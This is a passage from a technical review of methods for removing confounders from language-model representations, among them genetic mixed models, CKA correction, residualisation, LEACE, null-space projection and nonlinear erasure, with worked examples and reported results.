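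Nobody appears to have published an attempt at any of these. In *Select-Additive Learning*, Wang, Meghawat and colleagues (2016) made a related but reversed assumption about a neural network, that the confounder occupies only some of the dimensions.

A more promising option is to compute K from something other than the activations. Mandt, Wenzel and colleagues point out in *Sparse Probit Linear Mixed Model* (2017) that K can hold any measure of similarity. To correct for age, for example, an entry can be 1 if two people are the same age and 0 if not. For texts, an entry could be 1 if two texts have the same source. Without source labels, a researcher could use the number of words two texts share, but this would also remove any part of the concept that shows in the wording. In Noël's set of test and deployment prompts, word counts alone predicted the label almost perfectly, so this correction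 would leave little to find.

Mandt and colleagues also adapted the mixed model to yes-or-no outcomes, which most probes predict. Their version in effect gives every feature two weights. One is small for every feature, to absorb the confounder, and the other is zero for most features and large for a few, to capture real effects. Its accuracy was up to 5 percentage points higher than that of three alternatives, and the features it selected were less correlated with the main axis of confounding. One of the three datasets was about malicious software rather than genetics.

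The design assumes that confounding is widespread and real effects are few. That could suit learned features if a handful of them represent the concept. But the concept is often spread across many raw coordinates, and the model would then treat part of it as confounding.

### Comparing networks after removing input similarity

The closest published use of a relatedness matrix on neural networks is for a different task, measuring how similar two networks are. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from a standard method called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks are given the same inputs, and each network gets a table showing how similar its representations are for every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two tables and gives a score of 1 if they match up to scale.

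The problem is that two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of any network, even a random one. Cui and colleagues call this the "population structure" of the inputs. They correct for it in three steps:

1. They make a third table, K⁰, with the similarity of every pair of raw inputs.
2. They regress each network's table K on K⁰ across all pairs and subtract the prediction, which leaves K − αK⁰, where α is the fitted coefficient.
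3. They remove any negative eigenvalues, which a valid similarity table can't have, and compute CKA on what remains.

A demonstration of the correction used 20 images and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Before the correction, two networks with parameters scrambled by random noise had a similarity score of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images scored 0.95. After the correction, the related pair scored higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.43 for the random pair.

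In a larger test, Cui and colleagues paired a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the trained network's weights or by shuffling them.

| Block of layers | CKA, against noise | CKA, against shuffling | Corrected, against noise | Corrected, against shuffling |
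|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction works well in the first half of the network but hardly at all in the second. Cui and colleagues suggest two explanations. The two kinds of network may really differ in their deep layers, because they learned to recognise different objects. Or the effect of the input may no longer be additive after many nonlinear layers, in which case αK⁰ is the wrong quantity to subtract.

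They tested the second explanation by subtracting the previous layer's similarity table instead of the input's. In block 5, detection rose from 4% to 78% against shuffled networks but stayed at 0% against noisy ones. In block 4, it fell from 100% to 42% against noisy ones. This version also discards whatever a layer shares with the previous one, which includes most of what the network has computed so far. This is discouraging for probes, because researchers usually look for abstract concepts in the middle and later layers.

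In the paper's one experiment with a language model, Cui and colleagues trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected language similarity to correlate positively with CKA, because training on a language less like English should change the model more. The rank correlation was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. They ran the training ten times, but the high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment used only four languages.

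The correction uses a term from genetics and a standard method from biostatistics, regression on a covariate. It does not use a mixed model or test whether a probe detects a concept or a confounder.

### Confounder removal by a mixed-model researcher

Haohan Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on mixed models for genome-wide studies and on confounding in neural networks at the same time. Three papers from 2016 to 2019 show that little of the genetic methodology carried over to neural networks, though it easily could have.

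*Select-Additive Learning* dealt with networks that judge whether a speaker in a video expresses a positive or negative opinion. In the training data, each speaker appeared in one video and opinions depended strongly on who was speaking, so a network could learn, for example, to associate glasses with negative opinions. Wang and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the representation from the speaker's identity, to find the dimensions that identity affects. They then added noise to those dimensions and retrained the classifier to ignore them. Accuracy on a new set of videos rose from 61.1% to 66.7% when the network used words, sound and images together, though it fell in two of the 21 comparisons. The method does not use a mixed model, but the paper cites Wang's work on mixed models for the concept of a confounder.

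Wang, Wu and Xing (2018), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict a diagnosis from medical data. They replaced its last layer with one that predicts the confounder, such as the patient's sex, and continued training. They then returned to the original network and set to zero the 20% to 25% of the tracked weights that had changed most during the further training. Accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.7% in outlining part of the heart, and from 73.3% to 75.0% in detecting confusion from brain waves.

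In a brain tumour task, most networks improved but one got worse. All the healthy scans came from one imaging technique and all the tumour scans from another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a network could score well by recognising the type of scan. The method, which takes nothing from genetics, did not address this confounder.

The link is closest in Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*. They wanted image classifiers to rely on shapes and not on texture, which often differs between datasets. One part of their network can capture texture but very little else. Its output, F_G, serves as the confounder, and the method subtracts from the full output F_A whatever a regression on F_G predicts:

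F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A

This is the residualisation that EIGENSTRAT applies to genotypes and traits, with a texture measure in place of ancestry. Wang and colleagues tested their method, HEX, on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.2%. A network about three times as large that was also given the style of each training image reached 70.3%.

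The formula fails when F_GᵀF_G has no inverse. In an appendix, the researchers solve this by adding a small constant to the diagonal. They estimate the constant with a method from Wang's own mixed model for genome-wide studies, the only component that came directly from a genetic mixed model. But they found the estimate slow and sensitive to noise, and they advise using larger batches of images instead.

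HEX's subtraction also removes some useful information about the object, because the texture part picks up a little of it. This slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary images of handwritten digits.

### Ancestry inside a network, and more recent work

In *Improving genetic risk prediction across diverse population by disentangling ancestry representations*, Gyawali, Le Guen and colleagues (2023) address ancestry as a confounder inside a neural network that predicts the risk of Alzheimer's disease from genetic data. They designed the network to keep ancestry separate from disease-related information in its representation. It predicted risk better than standard methods in minority populations, including people of mixed ancestry, and did not need people to report their own ancestry.

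This shows that correcting for ancestry during training can help a network. It is weaker evidence that the representation no longer contains ancestry, since predictions can improve even if some ancestry information remains. It also provides little evidence about probes, which researchers apply to models that someone else has already trained.

More recent work has extended mixed models to new kinds of prediction. *Penalized mixed models to adjust for batch effects and unobserved confounding* (2025) covers regression with very many variables in general, and Nava and colleagues cover boosted decision trees. A researcher could enter a network's learned features as the variables in either method, but neither paper does this.

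### What researchers have tested on language-model probes

Very little of the genetic toolkit has had a direct test. The table covers the methods described so far.

| Genetic method | Closest test on neural networks | Test as a correction for a confounded language-model probe |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic control | None known | None known |
| LD score regression | None known | None known |
| Removing leading components | Word embeddings; massive activations | None known; Delisle and Tan measured only the effect on accuracy |
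| Residualising on a labelled confounder | Image texture (Wang and colleagues) | Sahoo and colleagues, with a confounder identical to the label |
| Mixed model with a relatedness matrix | Similarity tables (Cui and colleagues), without a mixed model | None known |
| Leaving out one chromosome | None known | None known |

Researchers could first test a mixed model on Devbunova's four groups of prompts, which already have labels for both purpose and format. They could set the format labels aside, compute K from the layout of the prompts, and test learned features one at a time for association with purpose. They could then use the format labels to check whether the correction had removed the features that only track format, and whether any features that track purpose remained.

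## How can a labelled confounder be removed from a representation?

Principal components and relatedness matrices estimate unlabelled confounders, but a label often exists. The people who assemble a dataset usually know each text's source website, language and length. A researcher can give such a label to the probe as an extra input, compare only texts with the same label, or remove information about the label from the representation before training the probe.

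### Giving the label to the probe

In the two-source example, a probe given only the source label is right about false claims 70% of the time. Adding the activations doesn't raise that score, so they contribute nothing beyond the source.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method in *Conditional probing* (2021). They train one probe on a baseline, such as word identity, and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. Earlier comparisons trained the second probe on the representation alone, which penalises a representation for lacking information the baseline already supplies. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer alone does worse than a probe on word identity, and the older comparison gives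 a negative score. The conditional score is positive because the layer adds information that word identity lacks.

The choice affected their results on ELMo, an early language model. The older comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the second layer encoding less information about word identity. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond word identity also lasted into much deeper layers than the older comparison indicated. For sentiment and named entities, conditioning made no difference.

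The method assumes that the baseline probe is well fitted. If that probe misses something it could have learned, the method wrongly attributes it to the representation. Braun's text-only classifier caused false positives in this way when it had 1,200 inputs. The risk is smaller with a single source label because there is very little to estimate.

Shen and colleagues' encoding probe predicts activations from labelled properties, instead of predicting labels from activations. They remove one set of properties at a time and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. In the two-source example, regressing the feature on both labels would give a coefficient of 0.6 for the source and 0 for the false claim.

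Shen and colleagues used this method to test whether BERT represents syntax or only the words that tend to occur with it. Removing the syntactic properties raised the unexplained variance even with word embeddings still in the regression, so the syntactic properties explained some variance that the embeddings did not. Removing the word embeddings raised it more. However, the embeddings are only a proxy for word identity, so some of the variance attributed to syntax could come from information about the words that the embeddings miss.

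They also found that a property can be easy to decode while explaining very little of a representation. After they trained a speech model to identify speakers, a probe could still recognise speech sounds from its top layers. But removing the sounds from the regression barely changed the unexplained variance, while removing the speaker's identity left nearly all of the variance unexplained. These rankings need care, because a set of properties with more or richer variables can explain more.

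### Comparing texts within a source

A researcher can also train and test a separate probe within each source. Among forum posts alone, the false association in the example disappears. This works even if the source changes the activations in a complicated way, whereas adding a source label as an input to a linear probe can only shift the scores of all forum posts by the same amount.

This method leaves less data for training the probe. Only 200 of the 1,000 newspaper articles contain a false claim, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 texts perfectly, so its accuracy on new texts may be poor. Length is continuous, so it has to be divided into bands, and some variation remains within each band. The method does not work when a source contains only one value of the concept, as with the three reasoning benchmarks.

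One can keep the full sample by subtracting each source's average activations from the activations of its texts, then fitting a single probe to all the texts. This is residualisation on a categorical label and the simplest form of concept erasure.

### When no linear predictor can find the label

*Concept erasure* transforms representations so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen label. For linear predictors, the goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the squared and logistic losses that most probes minimise.

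Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear guardedness holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the label. This condition is equivalent to every activation having zero covariance with the label.

If the two sources have the same average representation, no linear predictor of the source can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor's average output over all forum posts equals its output for the average forum post. Because the loss is convex, replacing each text's representation with the average for its source never raises the expected loss. When the averages are equal, every text then has the same representation, so the predictor gives the same output for all of them. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor with a small weight in the direction of the difference has a lower expected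 logistic loss than the best constant guess.

Once the source has been erased, every linear probe gives forum posts and newspaper articles the same average score, so the probe that labels every forum post false is no longer possible.

The guarantee covers only averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the averages are equal. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every article, +1 for 80% of posts and −4 for the rest. Both sources average 0, but in a balanced sample, the rule "above 0.5 means a post" is right 90% of the time. Ordinary probe training would give this coordinate a weight of zero because it minimises a convex loss, but a researcher who ranked the texts by this coordinate would still notice the difference.

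### The LEACE formula

Many transformations make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest mean squared change of any linear transformation plus a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, rescales the centred activations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction.
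2. **Project.** The matrix P keeps only the part of the whitened activations that lies in the directions of their covariance with the label. For a label with two values, there is only one such direction.
3. **Unwhiten and subtract.** The matrix W⁺ returns this part to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from x.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the formula with a two-coordinate representation. In terms of texts, let the topic t be +1 or −1 and the source s be +1 for posts and −1 for articles, with all four combinations equally common. The first coordinate is t and the second is t + s.

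| Topic | Source | Original | Second coordinate deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Post | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | Article | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | Post | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | Article | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | | 2 | 1 |

Both corrections make posts and articles identical, but LEACE changes the representation half as much because it keeps the topic in the second coordinate.

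With a two-valued label, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − v · vᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where v is the covariance of the activations with the label. In the example, v is (0, 1), the rows of Σ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and vᵀΣ⁻¹ works out to (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so LEACE subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second coordinate, and x₂ − x₁ is exactly the source.

The vector Σ⁻¹v also gives the weights of a least-squares probe for the source. In effect, LEACE estimates each text's source from its activations and then subtracts the effect of that source. The first coordinate carries no information about the source on its own, but it shows how much of the second coordinate comes from the topic.

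Researchers who steer models often remove a concept by deleting the direction between two average activations. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this shortcut is the same as LEACE if the activations are already whitened, but raw activations rarely are. In the example, the shortcut deletes the whole second coordinate.

### Comparison with residualisation and EIGENSTRAT

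Residualisation subtracts the effect of the true source instead of an estimate, so it needs the label for every new text. LEACE needs labels only to compute v, μ and Σ, and a researcher can then apply it to unlabelled texts. Belrose and colleagues call residualisation "Oracle LEACE" and prove that it makes the smallest change of any method that brings the covariance to zero.

The simplified formula shows what it costs to do without the label. If the least-squares probe explains a share R² of the variance in the source, LEACE's mean squared change is 1/R² times that of residualisation. A probe that explains half of the variance doubles the change. In the two-coordinate example, the activations determine the source exactly, so the two methods give the same result. (Either method can also remove part of a concept that is correlated with the source.)

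EIGENSTRAT adjusts the trait as well as the variant, whereas LEACE and residualisation don't adjust the concept label. For a least-squares probe, this difference doesn't change the weights. The corrected activations have no covariance with the source, so the part of the label that the source predicts can't influence the weights.

Adjusting the label can still make a significance test more sensitive. In the two-source example, the false-claim label has a variance of 0.24 overall but 0.20 within the average source. A feature with a real link to false claims would therefore have a chi-squared statistic about 20% higher if the researcher adjusted the label too.

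### Erasing labels from BERT and larger models

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations.

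Erasing a label at one layer is enough for a probe that reads only that layer. A test of whether the model uses the information has to erase it at later layers too, because they may rebuild it. This may have happened when Srivastav deleted a language component. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part-of-speech information at the input to every layer. They fitted an eraser at the first layer, passed the erased activations to the next layer, fitted another eraser there, and so on.

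Erasing part of speech this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An eraser that skips the whitening step raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have led the researchers to overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech.

### Iterative null-space projection

Before LEACE, many researchers used *iterative null-space projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the label, deletes the direction of its weights from every representation, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than chance.

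The iterative method tends to delete far more than necessary. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds on BERT to remove 18 part-of-speech tags, which deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions. A classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings by deleting only the direction between the average embeddings of the two gender groups. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

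The example with topic and source shows why one round may not be enough. The best classifier for the source has weights (−1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves only the mean of the two coordinates, which is 1.5 or −0.5 for posts and 0.5 or −1.5 for articles. Posts still average 0.5 and articles −0.5, so a second round is needed. That round deletes everything that remains, including the topic.

If the two coordinates were t and s instead of t and t + s, a single round would remove the source and leave the topic intact. Yet both versions contain the same information, because adding or subtracting coordinates converts one into the other. Jin, Dong and colleagues proved this more generally in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026). For a concept and an unrelated variable that both follow a normal distribution, the method takes one round if each has its own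 coordinate and two if the concept's coordinate contains any amount of the other variable. In both cases, removing the right single direction is enough.

Very weak mixing has little practical effect. In simulations with 4,000 samples and a target with two parts, the method stopped after one round in all 20 runs, both without mixing and with a mixing weight of 0.25. At every tested weight of 0.5 or more, it took at least two rounds in all 20 runs. In another test, mixing raised the number of rounds from two to eight, but it stayed at two when the researchers measured directions relative to the covariance of the data, as LEACE does by whitening.

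The proof shows that the number of rounds depends on the choice of coordinates. It therefore can't be the number of directions a network uses for a concept, although some researchers have treated it that way. The proof doesn't affect whether erasure hides the label from linear predictors.

### Document embeddings with the source or language erased

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of erasing a labelled confounder. It studies document embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Researchers use them to group or search documents. Two texts from the same source or in the same language often have similar embeddings even when their topics differ.

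Fan and colleagues computed embeddings with ten models, used LEACE to erase the source or the language, and then ran two kinds of test. In the first, they grouped newspaper articles, congressional bill summaries and executive orders into 21 clusters and compared these with 21 policy topics. They measured purity, which is high when each cluster contains mostly one topic. In the second, they searched for a document's counterpart in another source or language and measured Recall@1, the share of searches in which the counterpart came first.

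| Test | Erased | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, bills and newspapers | Source | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Purity, orders and newspapers | Source | E5-small | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| Recall@1, US Supreme Court summaries from LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | E5-small | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Recall@1, news in English and other languages | Language | E5-large | 0.436 | 0.592 |
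| Recall@1, Swiss court summaries in German and Italian | Language | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Recall@1, Swiss court summaries in German and Italian | Language | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Recall@1, Swiss court summaries in French and Italian | Language | Nomic-v2 | 0.968 | 0.979 |

Purity and Recall@1 rose for all ten models in every setting, but by very different amounts. The largest increase was from 0.18 to 0.83. MiniLM improved in the same test but still found only 2.3% of the counterparts, presumably because it represents the content of German and Italian texts poorly, which erasing the language can't fix.

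They also checked for side effects by applying erasers fitted on the policy texts and the US court summaries to unrelated tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings. Across eight legal and news search tasks and two models, no score fell by more than 0.009. A large loss was unlikely anyway, because with two sources LEACE removes only one direction out of hundreds.

Deleting the first principal component instead gave less consistent gains in the US court searches and sharply lowered scores on MTEB's legal tasks. In the Swiss data, that component separated German from French almost perfectly. Across the search tests, the gain from LEACE was larger where the first component explained more of the variance (correlation of 0.79).

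Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum of content, labelled confounders, unlabelled confounders and noise. Erasure removes only the labelled confounders, and they say it is unclear whether the bias from the unlabelled ones will grow or shrink. They tried generating labels automatically, but this did not improve the results. Erasure also did not help when the label had too many values, as with the source of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a handful of articles.

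Their model also assumes that content and confounder are uncorrelated. The Swiss data nearly meet this assumption because the court summaries are parallel texts in each language. In a confounded probing dataset, however, the two are correlated by definition. The study is therefore strong evidence that erasure can remove a nuisance variable from embeddings, but weaker evidence that it can correct a confounded probe.

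### Nonlinear erasure

LEACE prevents only linear predictors from recovering the source. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 for posts, equally often, and 0 for articles. Its average is 0 for both sources, so LEACE doesn't change it, but a small neural network can identify the source perfectly from the coordinate's absolute value. Preventing this requires the representation to be statistically independent of the source.

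In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti try to make the representation independent of the label. They replace covariance with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Like CKA, the score for comparing two networks, HSIC measures how closely two tables of similarities match, here one for the representations and one for the labels. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the label are independent.

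Earlier methods mapped representations into a larger set of nonlinear features and erased the label linearly there. This stops predictors that are linear in those particular features, but other nonlinear predictors may still succeed. Obliviator instead trains a series of encoders to produce a new representation with a low HSIC. Each round has two steps:

1. An encoder reduces the HSIC with the unwanted label while keeping the new representation similar to the original one and to the previous round's. If the researcher has labels for a task such as predicting professions, the encoder also preserves information about them.
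2. The method selects nonlinear functions of the result that retain as much of this useful information as possible and have no covariance with the unwanted label. Their values become the input to the next round.

After each round, Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear classifiers to recover the unwanted label and reported the highest accuracy. The label was gender in the biographies and race, inferred from dialect, in two sets of tweets. With the best earlier methods, accuracy stayed 8 to 12 percentage points above chance on ordinary BERT representations, and 12 to 14 points above on a version of BERT trained further for each task. With Obliviator, accuracy was close to chance on all three datasets.

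Making a representation independent of a confounder can reduce performance on the task. The loss was smaller when Obliviator had the task labels, and smaller for representations from DeepSeek and Llama than for those from BERT. It grew when Akbari and colleagues skewed the sample so that one dialect was more common among happy tweets and the other among sad ones, which they attribute to a less accurate estimate of HSIC.

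Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a skewed sample, even with a perfect estimate. In the two-source example, a prediction that is independent of the source must label the same share of posts and articles as false, but false claims appear in 60% of posts and 20% of articles. Even if every false claim could be identified from the original representation, predictions from the erased representation could be right at most 80% of the time.

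*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler design. An encoder turns the representation x into an erased version z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the unwanted label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between z and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z only needs to keep the other information required to reconstruct x.

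They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the label, no predictor can recover the label from z, and z keeps as much information about x as any representation independent of the label could. The proof assumes that the label is independent of all the other content in x, an assumption that confounding violates. It also covers only the ideal result, which training on a finite sample may not reach. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses.

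Simai and colleagues used the biographies to compare how accurately professions could still be predicted after each method had made gender about equally hard to recover. Their method used no profession labels, while the Obliviator ranges include versions with and without them.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
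| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

For BERT, chance is about 56%, so gender was nearly unrecoverable. The LLaMA result is a less complete erasure.

These tests can't show that a representation is independent of the label, because an untried classifier might still recover it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could encode the label in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message.

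Nonlinear erasure is worth using mainly when the probe is itself nonlinear, like the small neural networks that Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used to detect training data. A linear probe trained in the usual way can't use the information LEACE leaves behind to tell the sources apart. On BERT representations of biographies, LEACE lowered the accuracy of predicting profession by two points, and the better of the two nonlinear methods lowered it by about five, although the figures come from separate studies.

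## What goes wrong when the confounder is known and removed?

Removing a confounder can make a probe worse, even when the researcher has a label for the confounder. The removal can add information about the confounder to the data, or leave the confounder detectable among texts that share the same concept label. It can also remove part of a real association or create a false one.

### Residuals that reveal the source

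In the two-source example, a learned feature is active on 80% of forum posts and 20% of newspaper articles. Suppose it has the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The simplest correction subtracts each source's average, which is 0.8 for posts and 0.2 for articles.

| Texts | Number | Before | After | Share with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, feature active | 800 | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
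| Posts, feature inactive | 200 | 0 | −0.8 | 60% |
| Articles, feature active | 200 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Articles, feature inactive | 800 | 0 | −0.2 | 20% |

The feature now averages zero in both sources, so it has no linear correlation with the source. But each of its four values occurs in only one source. A decision tree, which sorts texts by comparing the feature with thresholds, can therefore separate posts from articles using thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. It can then label every post a false claim and be right 70% of the time, whereas the uncorrected feature allowed only 62%. A linear probe can't do this, because posts and articles alternate along the scale.

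Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, found the same effect in ordinary machine-learning data. As an extreme case, they first treated the outcome they wanted to predict as the confounder and residualised every feature on it. The AUROC of a small decision tree predicting whether bank customers would open a term deposit rose from 0.75 to 0.98, even though residualising should have made the features useless for predicting the outcome.

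Removing irrelevant variation sometimes uncovers a real pattern, which could explain a rise like this. To test this, the researchers shuffled each feature among the customers before residualising, so that any real link with the outcome was destroyed. On the shuffled data, the AUROC was 0.52 without residualisation and 0.98 with it.

After residualisation, shuffled features can reveal the group because of tiny chance differences between the group averages. Suppose 1,000 customers opened a deposit and 1,000 did not, and a shuffled yes-or-no feature is present in 500 of the first group and 501 of the second. Subtracting the group averages turns "yes" into 0.500 in the first group and 0.499 in the second, and "no" into −0.500 and −0.501, so the exact value identifies a customer's group. Using simulated features, Hamdan and colleagues found that a yes-or-no feature that was exactly as common in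 both groups stayed at an AUROC of 0.5 after residualisation. When they swapped two of its values in each part of the data, the AUROC rose to 1.0.

This leakage is strongest when a feature's values repeat. With a normally distributed feature and an unrelated outcome, residualisation did not usefully improve prediction. When the same feature was first rounded to one decimal place, R² rose from −0.08, slightly worse than always guessing the average, to 0.70. Continuous features with skewed distributions or clusters of extreme values also leaked, but much less.

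The results for weaker confounders are more relevant in practice, because using the outcome itself as a confounder would require knowing it for every new case. Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounders with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the outcome. In 5 of 10 benchmark datasets, residualisation improved predictions for at least one of these strengths. The improvement was larger when the correlation was stronger.

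They also tried to diagnose ADHD from 6,016 measurements of speech in 126 people. Depression often accompanies ADHD, so they residualised the measurements on a depression score. The AUROC of a random forest rose from 0.71 to 0.91. It was still 0.84 when they shuffled the speech measurements before residualising, and when they replaced each measurement with the value predicted from the depression score. Those predicted values depend only on the depression score, so a model without any speech data would have done nearly as well.

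A researcher can run both checks on a probe whose accuracy rises after residualisation, but neither is conclusive. In one simulation, a feature and the outcome were linked only through the confounder, yet R² rose from 0.29 to 0.42 after residualisation. Shuffling did not reveal the problem (R² was −0.01), while the values predicted from the confounder gave an R² of 0.51.

Hamdan and colleagues did not test neural-network activations, but learned features have the kind of repeated values that cause the leak, because each feature is exactly zero on most texts. Subtracting each source's average turns those zeros into a different value for each source. A nonlinear probe could then read the source from any of thousands of features. Raw activations repeat values much less often, so their risk is probably lower.

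LEACE can't leak in this way because it never uses the true label of the text it is correcting. The corrected activations therefore can't contain more information about the source than the original activations did. This makes LEACE safer than residualisation when the probe is nonlinear.

### The source within each class

LEACE makes the average representation the same for posts and articles across the whole dataset, but the averages can still differ among texts with false claims and among texts without them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls the information about the confounder that remains among inputs with the same task label *conditional leakage*, and proves that some of it is unavoidable when the confounder and the concept are associated.

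The proof uses the law of total covariance. This splits the covariance between the representation x and the source z into a part within the two classes of text and a part between them:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Subscripts indicate the class, with 1 for texts that contain a false claim and 0 for the rest. The share of texts with a false claim is q. Within each class, μ is the average representation, ρ is the share of forum posts, and c is the covariance between representation and source.

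In the two-source example, q is 0.4, ρ₁ is 0.75 and ρ₀ is 0.33. LEACE sets the left side to zero, which gives

0.6c₀ + 0.4c₁ = −0.1(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the erased representation still separates the two classes on average, the right side isn't zero, so at least one of c₀ and c₁ is nonzero. A linear classifier can then still detect the source within the corresponding class.

A representation with two coordinates shows the effect. The first coordinate is 1 for a false claim and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a post and 0 for an article.

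| Text | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, false claim | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.5) | (1, 0.75) |
| Article, false claim | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.5) | (1, 0.75) |
| Post, no false claim | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.5) | (0, 0.33) |
| Article, no false claim | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.5) | (0, 0.33) |

LEACE removes the source from the second coordinate but adds it to the first, which used to record only whether the text contained a false claim. Posts contain more false claims than articles, so a perfect detector of false claims would give posts a higher average score. LEACE prevents any linear score from having a higher average for posts, so it has to lower the scores of posts and raise those of articles.

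The change makes the most common comparison harder, because the gap between a post with a false claim and an article without one shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The gap between an article with a false claim and a post without one grows to 1.4. In general, when the separation is the same in both sources, the first gap is multiplied by 1 − β and the second by 1 + β, where β is the difference in the concept's frequency between the two sources (here, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4).

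Real scores also contain noise. If the scores are normally distributed and the classes are Δ standard deviations apart within each source, the AUROC for separating posts with false claims from articles without them falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.4, it falls from 0.92 to 0.80.

A stronger eraser doesn't solve the problem. A nonlinear eraser could make the representation completely independent of the source. But if the representation still contains information about false claims, a classifier must still be able to detect the source among texts with the same label, though the classifier may have to be nonlinear.

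### Erasing within the classes instead

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) instead changes what the eraser removes. It sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the overall covariance at whatever value the association between source and concept implies. It uses the same formula as LEACE but removes the directions of c₀ and c₁, so it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Fitting it requires both labels for every text, but a researcher can then apply it to new texts without either label.

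In the table, TC-LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged and replaces the second with the share of posts in each class. Texts with the same label now have the same representation, whatever their source.

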